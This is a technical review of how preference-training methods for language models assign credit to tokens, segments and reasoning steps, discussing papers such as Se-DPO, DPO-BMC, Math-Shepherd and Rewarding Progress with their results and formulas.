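Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, argue that fixed token rewards go out of date. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ordinary DPO and tracked the implicit rewards on 200 samples across 15 checkpoints. The tokens with the largest implicit rewards, positive or negative, overlapped only 56% between early training and the end. In a separate run with their own method, the top fifth of tokens by learned credit overlapped 33.6% between early training and the end, compared with the 20% expected for two random fifths.

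Their method multiplies each token's implicit reward by a weight $c_t$ before adding up the response:

$$\sum_t c_t^{w}\,\hat r_t^{w}-\sum_t c_t^{l}\,\hat r_t^{l}$$

A small network sets each token's weight from the size of its implicit reward and the reference policy's entropy, which measures how uncertain that policy was about the next token. Implicit rewards were noisier where entropy was high. The weights average 1 within each response. Training begins with a short period of ordinary DPO, then updates the weights throughout the rest of the run. It took about 7% longer than DPO.

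The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with preferences from a model called ArmoRM. The first two columns are win rates in percent, and the MT-Bench score is a judge model's average rating out of 10. "Static credit" sets the weights once, at the end of the ordinary DPO period.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Static credit | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
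| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's responses on AlpacaEval 2 were 21% longer than DPO's, but its advantage was about as large after correcting for length, at 47.4% against 38.2%. The fall on MT-Bench is harder to dismiss, because the score also fell, from 8.0 to 7.4, when a different model supplied the preferences. In that run, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing and role-play but below 5 on reasoning, coding and mathematics. Two smaller models, trained by updating only a small set of added parameters, showed smaller gains and no such fall.

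These results don't settle whether credit has to keep changing during training. The static version froze its weights after about 4% of training, when implicit rewards are noisiest by Zhao and colleagues' own account. Weights from a fully trained DPO model would have been a fairer comparison. The checkpoints of any training run become more like the last one as the end approaches, whether or not the last one is right, so the fact that credit settles down is weak support for Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that it also becomes more reliable.

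### Does DPO put the credit in the right place?

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared token rewards on a prompt to sort the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and give the first one. A DPO model gave nearly uniform rewards to the tokens of both responses. It gave lower rewards to a few wrong tokens, such as "13", but missed finer differences between the responses. Their own method, DPO-BMC, gave higher rewards to important words such as "descending order" and penalized the wrong tokens more clearly.

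DPO-BMC changes both the data and the loss. GPT-4 edits the rejected response into a good answer, using the preferred response as a guide while staying close to the original. The edited version becomes the new preferred response. The loss gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the edited and rejected responses, with more weight for tokens that are less probable under the policy, up to a limit.

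The researchers also tested each change alone on Llama 3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, DPO scored 16.0%, the new weights alone 17.7%, the edited pairs alone 20.6%, and both together 22.4%. On Arena-Hard, all four scored between 16.8% and 18.1%. Most of the AlpacaEval gain came from the edited pairs. This fits the point about shared wording, because there are fewer ways to divide the credit when two responses differ in fewer places. The edited pairs may also have helped simply because GPT-4's edits were good answers to learn from.

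DPO adds up token rewards without weights, but the rewards themselves can be very unequal. The lack of weights therefore doesn't support Jiang and colleagues' claim that DPO treats all tokens as contributing equally. The derivation in *From r to Q* requires this unweighted sum, so Zhao and colleagues accept that their own loss, which gives tokens different weights, is only an approximation.

It also isn't clear that "descending order" deserves a high reward. The prompt contains those words, so the reference policy was probably close to certain to repeat them. If it gave a token a probability of 0.95, the largest possible implicit reward at $\beta=0.1$ is $0.1\times\log(1/0.95)$, or about 0.005. A reward that small is a reasonable measure of how much better the token was than the alternatives, though not of how much the words matter to a reader. This argument doesn't account for the wrong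 tokens that DPO failed to penalize. One set of pictures comes from a single prompt and the other from a handful of summaries, so neither shows how often DPO divides credit well.

### Sensitivity to wording

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) criticize implicit rewards more systematically. They compared these rewards with ordinary reward models trained on the same pairs, with the same loss and from the same starting model. The two differ only in how they compute the score. An ordinary reward model applies an added layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response, whereas the implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the specific tokens in that response.

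Suppose that training changes only the last layer of both an ordinary reward model and the implicit one. After an update on one pair, the ordinary reward model raises the score of any new response whose representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. Representations capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response also scores higher. In the implicit reward model, raising one word's probability lowers the probability of others that could have taken its place.

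A one-word answer shows the effect. Suppose the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "sure" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "never" 0.1, and people preferred "yes" to "no". A small update changes the log-probabilities in proportion to these numbers:

| Answer | In the training pair? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| yes | preferred | +0.8 |
| no | rejected | −1.2 |
| sure | no | −0.2 |
| never | no | −0.2 |

The rewards for "sure" and "never" fall by exactly the same amount, even though "sure" means the same as "yes", so the model has not learned which of the two is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, the implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens with 50% accuracy however long training lasts. An ordinary reward model can rank them correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

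With longer responses, the implicit rewards can be less accurate than guessing. The researchers trained four small models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with four fixed ways of agreeing as the preferred responses and four ways of disagreeing as the rejected ones. Ordinary reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the ordinary reward models still had 100% accuracy, but the implicit rewards had about 2%, which means they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

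More realistic tests showed the same result, but less strongly. For six models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on general chat data, ordinary reward models were usually more accurate than implicit rewards when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. They were also more accurate on the unaltered test set. But when the subject changed to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did as well or better.

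These experiments rank whole responses and don't measure credit within them. They still matter here because a response's implicit reward is the sum of its token rewards, so if the sum is wrong, some of the token rewards must be wrong. But a model can rank responses fairly well and still give credit to the wrong tokens. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, DPO ranked 72.2% of held-out pairs correctly and DPO-BMC 73.6%, although the two divided the credit very differently in the paper's example.

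### What can defenders answer?

The paraphrase test was an extreme case because it used the same eight responses for every prompt, so a model could fit the training data perfectly by learning a few words. Razin and colleagues also rule out one of the more damaging explanations, that an implicit reward can accurately score only what its policy can write. They trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than an ordinary reward model (98.0%), although the policy never produced a correct route.

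The quality of implicit rewards also depends on what the responses contain. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models to turn questions into database queries. DPO made six of the models less accurate when the responses contained only the query, but improved all ten when the responses also contained written reasoning. Adding the reasoning also made the implicit rewards better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised DPO's gain in accuracy from 0.2 points to 4.5. PRIME, a method for training reasoning models, learns its implicit rewards from the correctness of answers instead of from preferences.

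The strongest theoretical reply, that the equation holds at the optimum, doesn't help much with sensitivity to wording. A policy in training keeps producing new phrasings, and the preference pairs cover few of them. Razin and colleagues found implicit rewards least reliable under these conditions.

Training can use implicit token rewards even if they are inaccurate. If the DPO model is fixed, the running total of these rewards can serve as a potential for reward shaping. Training then subtracts the total at the last token and adds the reward model's score, so the rewards for each response sum to that score. Misplaced credit can slow learning but can't change which response is best. For the same reason, the implicit rewards can't correct errors in the score.

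## What is gained by judging parts of a response?

If annotators mark the false sentence that decided their choice between two answers, training gets information that dividing a whole-response score can't recover.

### Asking people where the errors are

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected such marks on answers to ambiguous factual questions. A small language model, T5-large, wrote the answers from passages supplied with each question. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of three types of error.

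| Error | Unit judged | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, cut at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable claim | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole response | Any number, learned from comparisons | 0.3 |

Annotators could highlight text of any length, but two people rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence, or part of one, contained an error, so the researchers used those units. In PPO, the last token of each unit gets the unit's score times its weight:

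$$r_t=\sum_k w_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}[t=T_j^k]\,R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward model for error type $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in unit $j$.

Marking errors took annotators about six minutes per question, the same as giving whole-response preferences. But in that time they marked up and corrected only one answer, while the preference task had them compare four answers in all six possible pairs.

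A human evaluation on 200 questions compared a model trained on marked errors with one trained on preferences. The model trained on marked errors gave the more complete answer 19.5% of the time and the less complete one 9.5% of the time. It also made fewer errors of the other two types. On overall quality, it won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5%. If those comparisons also covered 200 questions, it won 61 and lost 49, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

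The preference baseline was also weak. Its reward model picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The completeness model was right on 70.9% of its own pairs. Some of the gain may therefore come from more accurate judgements rather than from attaching them to particular sentences. Giving the sum of the three models' scores as the reward at the last token would test this.

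Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of where rewards are placed. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and an automatic detector called Perspective scored the toxicity of each text from 0 to 1. Each sentence's reward was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. These rewards add up to a constant minus the final toxicity, so the goal was the same as with one final score. The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the worst one across prompts. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training on the final score and 0.081 after training on sentence rewards. However, the experiment used no human annotations, and the continuations were at most 48 tokens long.

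The question-answering rewards, by contrast, change the policy's objective. Each sentence without a detected factual error earns 0.5, so writing more of them increases the total reward. The relevance model limits this. Without it, answers became about three quarters longer because the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a third, but the share of sentences in which the factuality model detected no error fell from 86% to 76%. The researchers present adjusting the weights as a way to adapt a model to different users, and it also means that whoever sets the weights decides which answer is best.

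These results date from 2023 and come from models far smaller than those in use now. Some researchers have since tried to learn finer scores from ordinary preferences or get them from other language models, while others still ask people. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlight what they like and dislike, give a reason for each highlight, and then rank the two responses.

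### Learning segment scores from whole-response preferences

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a reward model to score segments of a response without labels for individual segments. They first cut each response where the next token is hard to predict, because the first token of a new phrase is usually harder to predict than the tokens within a phrase. They measure this with the entropy of the next-token distribution under the supervised model that training starts from, and a token starts a new segment if that entropy exceeds 1.75.

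The average of the segment scores then takes the place of the response's score in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$e(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r(s_i,a_i),\qquad P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\big(e(x,y_w)-e(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is a segment, $s_i$ is the prompt plus the text before the segment, and $N$ is the number of segments. The researchers chose the average after looking at their data and say other datasets may need a different rule. As with DPO, the preferences don't determine how to divide a score within a response.

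PPO, however, maximizes the sum of the segment scores. Adding 1 to every segment score would fit the preferences equally well, but it would add $N$ to the sum and favor responses with many segments. The scores therefore need a sensible zero point, which Yin and colleagues set according to position:

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{Mean}(p_i)}{\mathrm{Std}(p_i)},\qquad \mathrm{Mean}(p)=w_\mu\log p+b_\mu$$

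The position $p_i=i/N$ runs from near 0 to 1, and $\mathrm{Std}(p)$ has the same form as $\mathrm{Mean}(p)$. A linear regression on existing responses gives the coefficients. A segment that is average for its position then has a normalized score of about zero. PPO spreads each normalized score evenly over the segment's tokens and applies the usual KL penalty. Because $p_i$ depends on the final number of segments, an early segment's reward changes with the length of what follows, which can bias updates that use the reward-to-go.

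The table gives results for Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard figures are win rates in percent, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for length. The length column gives the average number of characters per response on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model → use in PPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9 | 1,473 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
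| Whole response → whole response | 27.1 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Sentence → sentence | 25.6 | 2,626 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| Token → token | 27.8 | 1,940 | 27.2 | 7.58 |
| Segment → segment | 31.1 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Whole response → segment | 14.4 | 691 | 11.1 | 6.61 |
| Segment → whole response | 27.2 | 2,079 | 30.9 | 7.38 |

Training with segment scores gave the best results on all three benchmarks. Llama 3 8B trained with segment scores got 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 30.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 21.2% and 18.7% when trained with whole-response scores. Token scores gave results in between.

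The gain depends heavily on the normalization. With no normalization, or with one mean and spread for all positions, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to between 17% and 20%, well below the result of training on whole-response scores. The gain also depends on how the reward is divided within a segment. Giving a segment's entire reward to a single token raised the Arena-Hard score from 34.0% to 39.1%, but it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.1% to 26.0% and made the responses longer.

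### Must the scores be used as they were trained?

The last two rows of the table show results with the reward models swapped. When a whole-response model scored segments, the policy ended up worse than before training on every benchmark, and its responses were less than half as long. Averaging the segment model's scores into a single final score worked about as well as using an ordinary reward model. Yin and colleagues conclude that segment rewards need a segment reward model, and that a segment reward model needs segment rewards.

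When the segment model scored only whole responses, the policies trained with it were no better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, so it was apparently no better at judging whole responses. Its advantage appeared only when PPO received a score for each segment, which is good evidence that it matters where in a response the rewards are given.

The failure of the whole-response model is harder to interpret. A reward model trained on finished responses will probably give unfinished ones a low score. If PPO adds up such scores after every segment, each extra segment lowers the policy's total reward, and the policy learns to stop early. The very short responses fit this explanation. A run that rewarded the change in score after each segment, as *RED* does for each token, would show whether the problem was the reward model itself or only how its scores were used.

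### Larger units, same score

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the single final score and groups tokens into larger actions. By default, these have a fixed length, such as five tokens. The policy still generates one token at a time, but the critic predicts values only between groups, and all the tokens in a group share one advantage.

Grouping tokens reduces the number of steps over which GAE passes the score back. In the earlier example of a 150-token response and an untrained critic, with $\lambda=0.95$, the first token got about 0.05% of the final score. Groups of five reduce the response to 30 actions, so the first token gets $0.95^{29}$ of the score, or about 23%. Ordinary PPO with $\lambda=0.99$ would give the first token nearly the same share, so it would be a useful baseline for measuring what grouping adds.

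When summarizing Reddit posts, Gemma 2B trained with grouping reached about the same reward in 1,700 updates as it did with ordinary PPO in 3,700. Human judges gave its summaries a 74% win rate over those from ordinary PPO, though on only 50 examples. In dialogue, the win rate was 52%. On programming problems, grouping raised the share that CodeGemma 7B solved on the first attempt from 7.0% to 9.5%.

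The best group size varied with the task and the measure. For summaries, the reward was highest when the whole summary was one action, which gives every token the same credit, but GPT-4 preferred summaries from the model trained with groups of five. In dialogue, groups of ten earned the highest reward. Fixed-length groups, which can cut through the middle of a phrase, earned more reward than groups that followed the grammar. The gain in reward therefore probably doesn't come from treating meaningful phrases as units, though Chai and colleagues give that as one reason for their method.

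*Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses finer scores mainly to decide which parts of a response to learn from. The method starts a new segment wherever the reward model's token scores change sharply, ignoring small changes near the threshold. Training then uses only the good segments of good responses and the bad segments of bad ones, so a correct quotation in a bad answer, for example, doesn't become less likely.

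Under this rule, if the reward model wrongly rates a segment as good, training can reinforce that segment when the response does well but can't penalize it when the response does badly. Ordinary training on the final score would eventually correct the mistake because it uses both cases.

Qwen2-7B averaged 79.5% across twelve benchmarks before this training. Ordinary DPO raised the average to 80.3%, and DPO with the method raised it to 81.1%. Ordinary PPO lowered it slightly to 79.2%, but PPO with the method raised it to 80.4%. Rejection sampling, which trains on the best of several sampled responses, lowered it to 78.6% on its own and raised it to 80.5% with the method. Leaving out parts of each response may help partly because it changes the model less.

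### Letting a language model mark the text

Language models can mark errors more cheaply than people. In *TLCR* (2024), GPT-4 receives a preferred and a rejected response and improves the rejected one with as few edits as possible. Tokens it removes or replaces count as negative, tokens it adds count as positive, and the rest are neutral. A second model learns to predict these labels. If it estimates that a token is positive with probability $D$, that token's reward is $2D-1$, which lies between −1 and 1.

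With Llama 2 7B as the policy, this method scored 5.04 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.68 for PPO on whole-response scores. Rounding the rewards to −1, 0 or 1 gave 4.89. PPO scored only 4.21 with an ordinary reward model trained on pairs of rejected and edited responses. GPT-4's edits were therefore useful for locating errors but poor for whole-response comparisons. The second model predicted the token labels with 81.4% accuracy, but those labels also came from GPT-4, so the figure doesn't measure agreement with people.

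The token rewards don't necessarily sum to a sensible judgement of the whole response. When the researchers kept only the positive rewards, the policy wrote longer responses to collect more of them, and when they kept only the negative ones, it wrote shorter responses.

*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the final score and adds rewards from a language model that reads the response and marks good and bad passages. Each token in a marked passage gets +1 or −1, multiplied by a small weight. When GPT-2 was trained this way to continue negative prompts in a positive tone, 59% of its continuations were positive, compared with 43% for PPO on the final score alone. The weight was 0.2, so ten tokens marked good would add 2 points, enough to cancel the final score of −2 in the paper's example.

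In the paper's experiment on toxic text, the passage rewards alone worked better than the final score. Toxicity and tone suit this method because they often depend on a few words, which a language model can locate. A weak argument or a missing caveat is harder to locate.

### How large should a unit be?

Short units can locate an error precisely. In an example from *TLCR*, an answer says that someone has run a company since 2008, and the second model penalizes only the "08". A score for the whole sentence would also penalize the correct name in it.

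A token may be only part of a word, and its contribution often depends on what comes next. Yin and colleagues show a token-level reward model that gives high scores to scattered pieces of words, even after a response starts repeating itself. Their segment-level model gives the repeated sentences low scores. Making the segments smaller, by lowering the entropy threshold from 1.75 to 1.5, also made the trained policy worse.

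Li and colleagues express the trade-off as an error formula:

$$\mathrm{err}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t\in S_k}(r_t-r_k)^2+c^2K$$

The response has $K$ segments, $S_k$ is the set of tokens in segment $k$, $r_t$ is the true reward of token $t$, and $r_k$ is the score of segment $k$. The first term measures the loss from giving different tokens the same score. The second term adds noise of size $c^2$ for each score.

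Suppose a 100-token response contains a ten-token false claim. Each token in the claim has a true reward of −1, and every other token has a reward of 0. If each segment's score is the average of its tokens' rewards, the first term is 9 when the whole response gets one score. With ten equal segments, it falls to 0 if one segment matches the claim exactly, but only to 5 if the claim is split evenly between two. The placement of segment boundaries can therefore matter as much as the number of segments.

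The noise term is less convincing. It counts each segment's noise once, although the noisy score applies to every token in the segment. If the noise were counted for each token, as in the first term, it would total $100c^2$ however the response is divided. Longer segments reduce this error only if a reward model can judge them more accurately, so that $c$ is smaller. A reward model can plausibly judge a sentence more accurately than a piece of a word, and the annotators in Wu and colleagues' study agreed more readily about sentences than about exact spans. The same may not be true of a long answer with several kinds of errors, which people also find difficult to judge as a whole.

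### Sound parts, bad whole

A response can be bad even if each sentence is good. Suppose a recipe begins "Bake the loaf at 180 °C for 50 minutes" and ends "After 30 minutes at 220 °C, take the loaf out." Either instruction might produce good bread, but a reader can't follow both.

Adding up separate scores for two sentences can't capture whether they agree. Suppose a recipe is worth 1 if its first and last sentences give the same temperature and 0 if they don't. The first sentence scores $f_1$ if it gives 180 °C and $f_2$ if it gives 220 °C, and the last sentence scores $g_1$ or $g_2$ in the same way. The consistent recipes require $f_1+g_1=1$ and $f_2+g_2=1$, so the four scores must add up to 2. But the inconsistent recipes require $f_1+g_2=0$ and $f_2+g_1=0$, so the same four scores must also add up to 0, which is impossible.

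The contradiction is no longer a problem if each sentence's score can depend on the text before it, as in Yin and colleagues' reward model. The last sentence then scores high if it agrees with the first and low if it doesn't. In principle, such scores can add up to any judgement of the whole response.

Scoring part of a response based only on the text so far causes problems when later text changes the meaning. Li and colleagues give the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". The first half alone looks like a false claim and would be penalized. The second half's score would then have to make up for the penalty, which may not be possible if scores are limited to +1 and −1. Li and colleagues also found that on general tasks such as writing articles, scores for individual steps were less accurate than scores for whole responses.

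Wu and colleagues' reward models avoid this by reading the finished response before scoring its parts. But such a model might assign the penalty for the contradiction to the first baking instruction. Since PPO uses the reward-to-go, the last sentence would then not be penalized, even though it created the contradiction.

Wu and colleagues score completeness for the whole response because missing information leaves no text to mark. Adding a whole-response score lets training penalize omissions and contradictions, but if the parts earn enough reward, the policy can still get the highest total reward from a response that fails as a whole.

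## How are step-by-step scores used to train reasoning models?

In mathematics, the natural unit to judge is a reasoning step, such as one line of a calculation. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution, while an outcome reward model (ORM) scores only the finished solution. The meaning of a step's score depends on the PRM's training labels, which may record whether the step is correct or how often a model reaches the right answer from that step.

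### Human labels and sampled endings

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people read solutions by a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 and label each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, such as a valid but unhelpful step. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH set of competition problems. The researchers used labels only up to the first wrong step, so the step labels contain the same information as one mark for the whole solution, except that they also locate the first mistake when the solution is wrong.

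The process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to predict each step's label after the step's last token, so it can score every step in one pass over a finished solution. Labels on obvious errors add little, so the researchers mostly asked people to label solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, this kind of selection made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

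In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labelers with sampled endings. From each step, a model called the completer writes eight endings, and a program checks their final answers. The step's soft label is the fraction of endings that are correct, and its hard label is 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise. They trained their PRM on hard labels because these fit easily into ordinary language-model training.

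These labels measure whether the completer can still succeed after a step, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a hard label of 1 if the completer repairs the mistake in any of its eight attempts. A correct step in a difficult problem can get a 0. If the completer succeeds from that step 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the label is 1 in 94% of cases, so hard labels barely distinguish that step from one that always leads to the right answer. Soft labels keep the distinction, but when the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from eight attempts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

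### Ranking solutions is a different test

The early evidence for PRMs came mostly from best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model generates many solutions to a problem and the reward model picks one. Given 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, Lightman and colleagues' PRM picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for their ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote among the answers. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better rankings in a smaller experiment where both were trained on the same ones. Given 256 solutions by LLaMA2-70B to each MATH problem, Wang, Li and colleagues' PRM picked a correct solution 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote.

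Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions, and said that doing so with reinforcement learning was outside their study. Their result shows that a PRM can recognize bad solutions, but not that its scores would work as rewards.

One reason is that ranking needs only one number per solution. Lightman and colleagues get it by multiplying the step scores, and Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest, but reinforcement learning normally adds rewards. Two invented solutions show how much the choice of method matters. The first has three steps, each scoring 0.9, and the second has nine steps scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.2.

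| Way of combining the scores | Three good steps | Nine good steps and one bad |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 2.7 | 8.3 |

The same scores rank the first solution higher in best-of-N selection but give the second one more reward in training. A PRM can also rank solutions well while giving the lowest score to the wrong step, because the ranking uses only the lowest score and not its position. The solutions in a ranking test also come from a fixed model, whereas training moves the policy toward whatever the PRM overrates. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues for judging PRMs by their effect on the policy that learns from them. The paper criticizes losses that fit each step's label separately, because they make precise labels critical. Its method, PRISM, trains the PRM on contrasts between steps.

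*Math-Shepherd* included a reinforcement-learning test that used PPO with a reward at the end of each step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and MATH.

| Model and test | Before | PPO with ORM | PPO with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

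The process reward model beat the learned outcome reward model in every comparison, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the training problems had known answers, so Wang, Li and colleagues could have used a program to check responses instead of a learned outcome model. Their results therefore don't show whether step scores add anything to an exact check.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, put the gain from automatically labeled PRMs at only 1–2% over ORMs and blamed the choice of reward. Like Jia and colleagues in their theoretical work, they favor the change in the chance of success over the chance itself. What is new is whose chance they measure. A separate model, the prover $\mu$, finishes the solution from before and after each step, and the difference in its success rate is the step's reward:

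$$A^\mu(s_t,a_t)=V^\mu(s_{t+1})-V^\mu(s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is a step, $s_t$ is the problem plus the steps before it, and $V^\mu$ is the prover's success rate. If the prover solves the problem 30% of the time before a step and 50% after it, the step's score is 0.2. In practice, a network called a process advantage verifier predicts this score. To create its training data, researchers sample solutions, then sample several endings from each point in them.

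Training adds this progress to the usual outcome signal. Each step's direction in parameter space gets the multiplier

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)+\alpha A^\mu(s_t,a_t)$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

### Why the prover should not be the policy

If the policy were its own prover, the multiplier would be

$$Q^\pi+\alpha A^\pi=(1+\alpha)\,Q^\pi-\alpha V^\pi$$

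The last term doesn't depend on the step chosen, so it is a baseline and contributes nothing to the expected update. This leaves only the outcome signal, scaled up by a constant factor.

A much weaker prover doesn't help, because it fails wherever it starts, so its progress is always near zero. Progress is also near zero for a much stronger prover, because it succeeds wherever it starts, even after a step that merely restates the question. Setlur and colleagues therefore look for a prover in between, and suggest starting with the policy's own best-of-K version, which samples K solutions and keeps the best. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, best-of-K succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, assuming it always recognizes a correct solution.

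The table compares a good and a bad step in two invented problems. In the harder problem, the policy succeeds 2% of the time after the good step and 1% after the bad one. In the easier problem, the rates are 50% and 30%.

| Prover | Gap in success rate, hard problem | Gap in success rate, easier problem |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Best of 32 | 0.20 | 0.00001 |

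Best-of-32 separates the steps of the hard problem twenty times as clearly as the policy does, but it is useless on the easier problem because it nearly always succeeds there. So the right prover depends on how hard the problem is for the current policy.

The paper's theorem states the trade-off more generally, for an idealized setting where the policy has a separate probability for every choice and $Q^\pi$ and $A^\mu$ are known exactly. The guaranteed improvement from one update grows with the variance of the prover's progress across the steps the policy might take, and shrinks if the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite ways. The prover doesn't have to be the better problem solver, so a weak prover can improve a stronger policy.

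The multiplier credits a step only with its own progress, whereas a policy gradient would normally also count the progress of later steps. With those later terms included, this would be potential-based shaping, and the expected update would be the same as with the outcome alone, whichever prover one chose. The prover therefore influences the expected update only because the formula omits the later terms, and that omission also means the guarantee for shaping doesn't apply.

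The prover can therefore push the policy toward the worse step. Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time after step A and 50% after step B, while the prover succeeds 20% of the time after A and 60% after B. With $\alpha=1$, B gets the larger multiplier until the policy's success rate is more than 40 points higher after A than after B. The theorem penalizes this kind of disagreement.

The benefit is clearest when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong. Outcome rewards then can't distinguish the solutions, but some of their steps may still make progress under a prover, and training can make those steps more likely. Setlur and colleagues describe this as better exploration. In a toy task, a policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens somewhere in its response. When trained with exact values for progress, the policy always succeeded after 350 iterations, while training on the outcome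 alone was ineffective. Only provers of moderate strength helped.

On MATH, the researchers trained Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many iterations to reach the same level. (The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures of over 6% and five to six times.) The original 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both sizes, though both policies overtook it within a few updates. The trained policies also produced more varied solutions, and their chance of finding at least one correct solution in up to 128 attempts was over 7% higher than after outcome-only training.

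The sixfold saving counts training iterations. It leaves out the endings that Setlur and colleagues had to sample to train the verifier.

### Step rewards from the final answer alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that collecting step labels by sampling endings takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. They get step scores from an ORM instead, by giving its score the same form as DPO's implicit reward:

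$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, itself a language model, and the prompt is omitted for brevity. The only labels are whether the final answers are right. As in DPO, the score is a sum of token rewards, and the sum up to token $t$, written $q_t$, is the score of the partial response.

Yuan and colleagues prove that this total is a kind of average over possible endings:

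$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\;\middle|\;y_{\le t}\right]$$

The proof uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1. $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ is the response's probability under $\pi_\phi$ divided by its probability under the reference policy. This ratio is the product of a ratio for the text so far and a ratio for the ending. Averaged over endings from the reference policy, the ending's ratio equals the total probability of all endings under $\pi_\phi$, which is 1, so only the ratio for the text so far remains.

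The exponential in $q_t$ gives extra weight to the best endings, so $q_t$ is not a plain average of the outcome reward, though Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation. If half the endings score 0.1 and half score −0.1, the plain average is 0, but $q_t$ is 0.066 with $\beta=0.05$, the value used in the experiments. Yuan and colleagues consider the extra weight an advantage. They argue that soft labels from sampled endings are too low, because a limited model misses solutions, that hard labels are too high, and that $q_t$ lies between the two.

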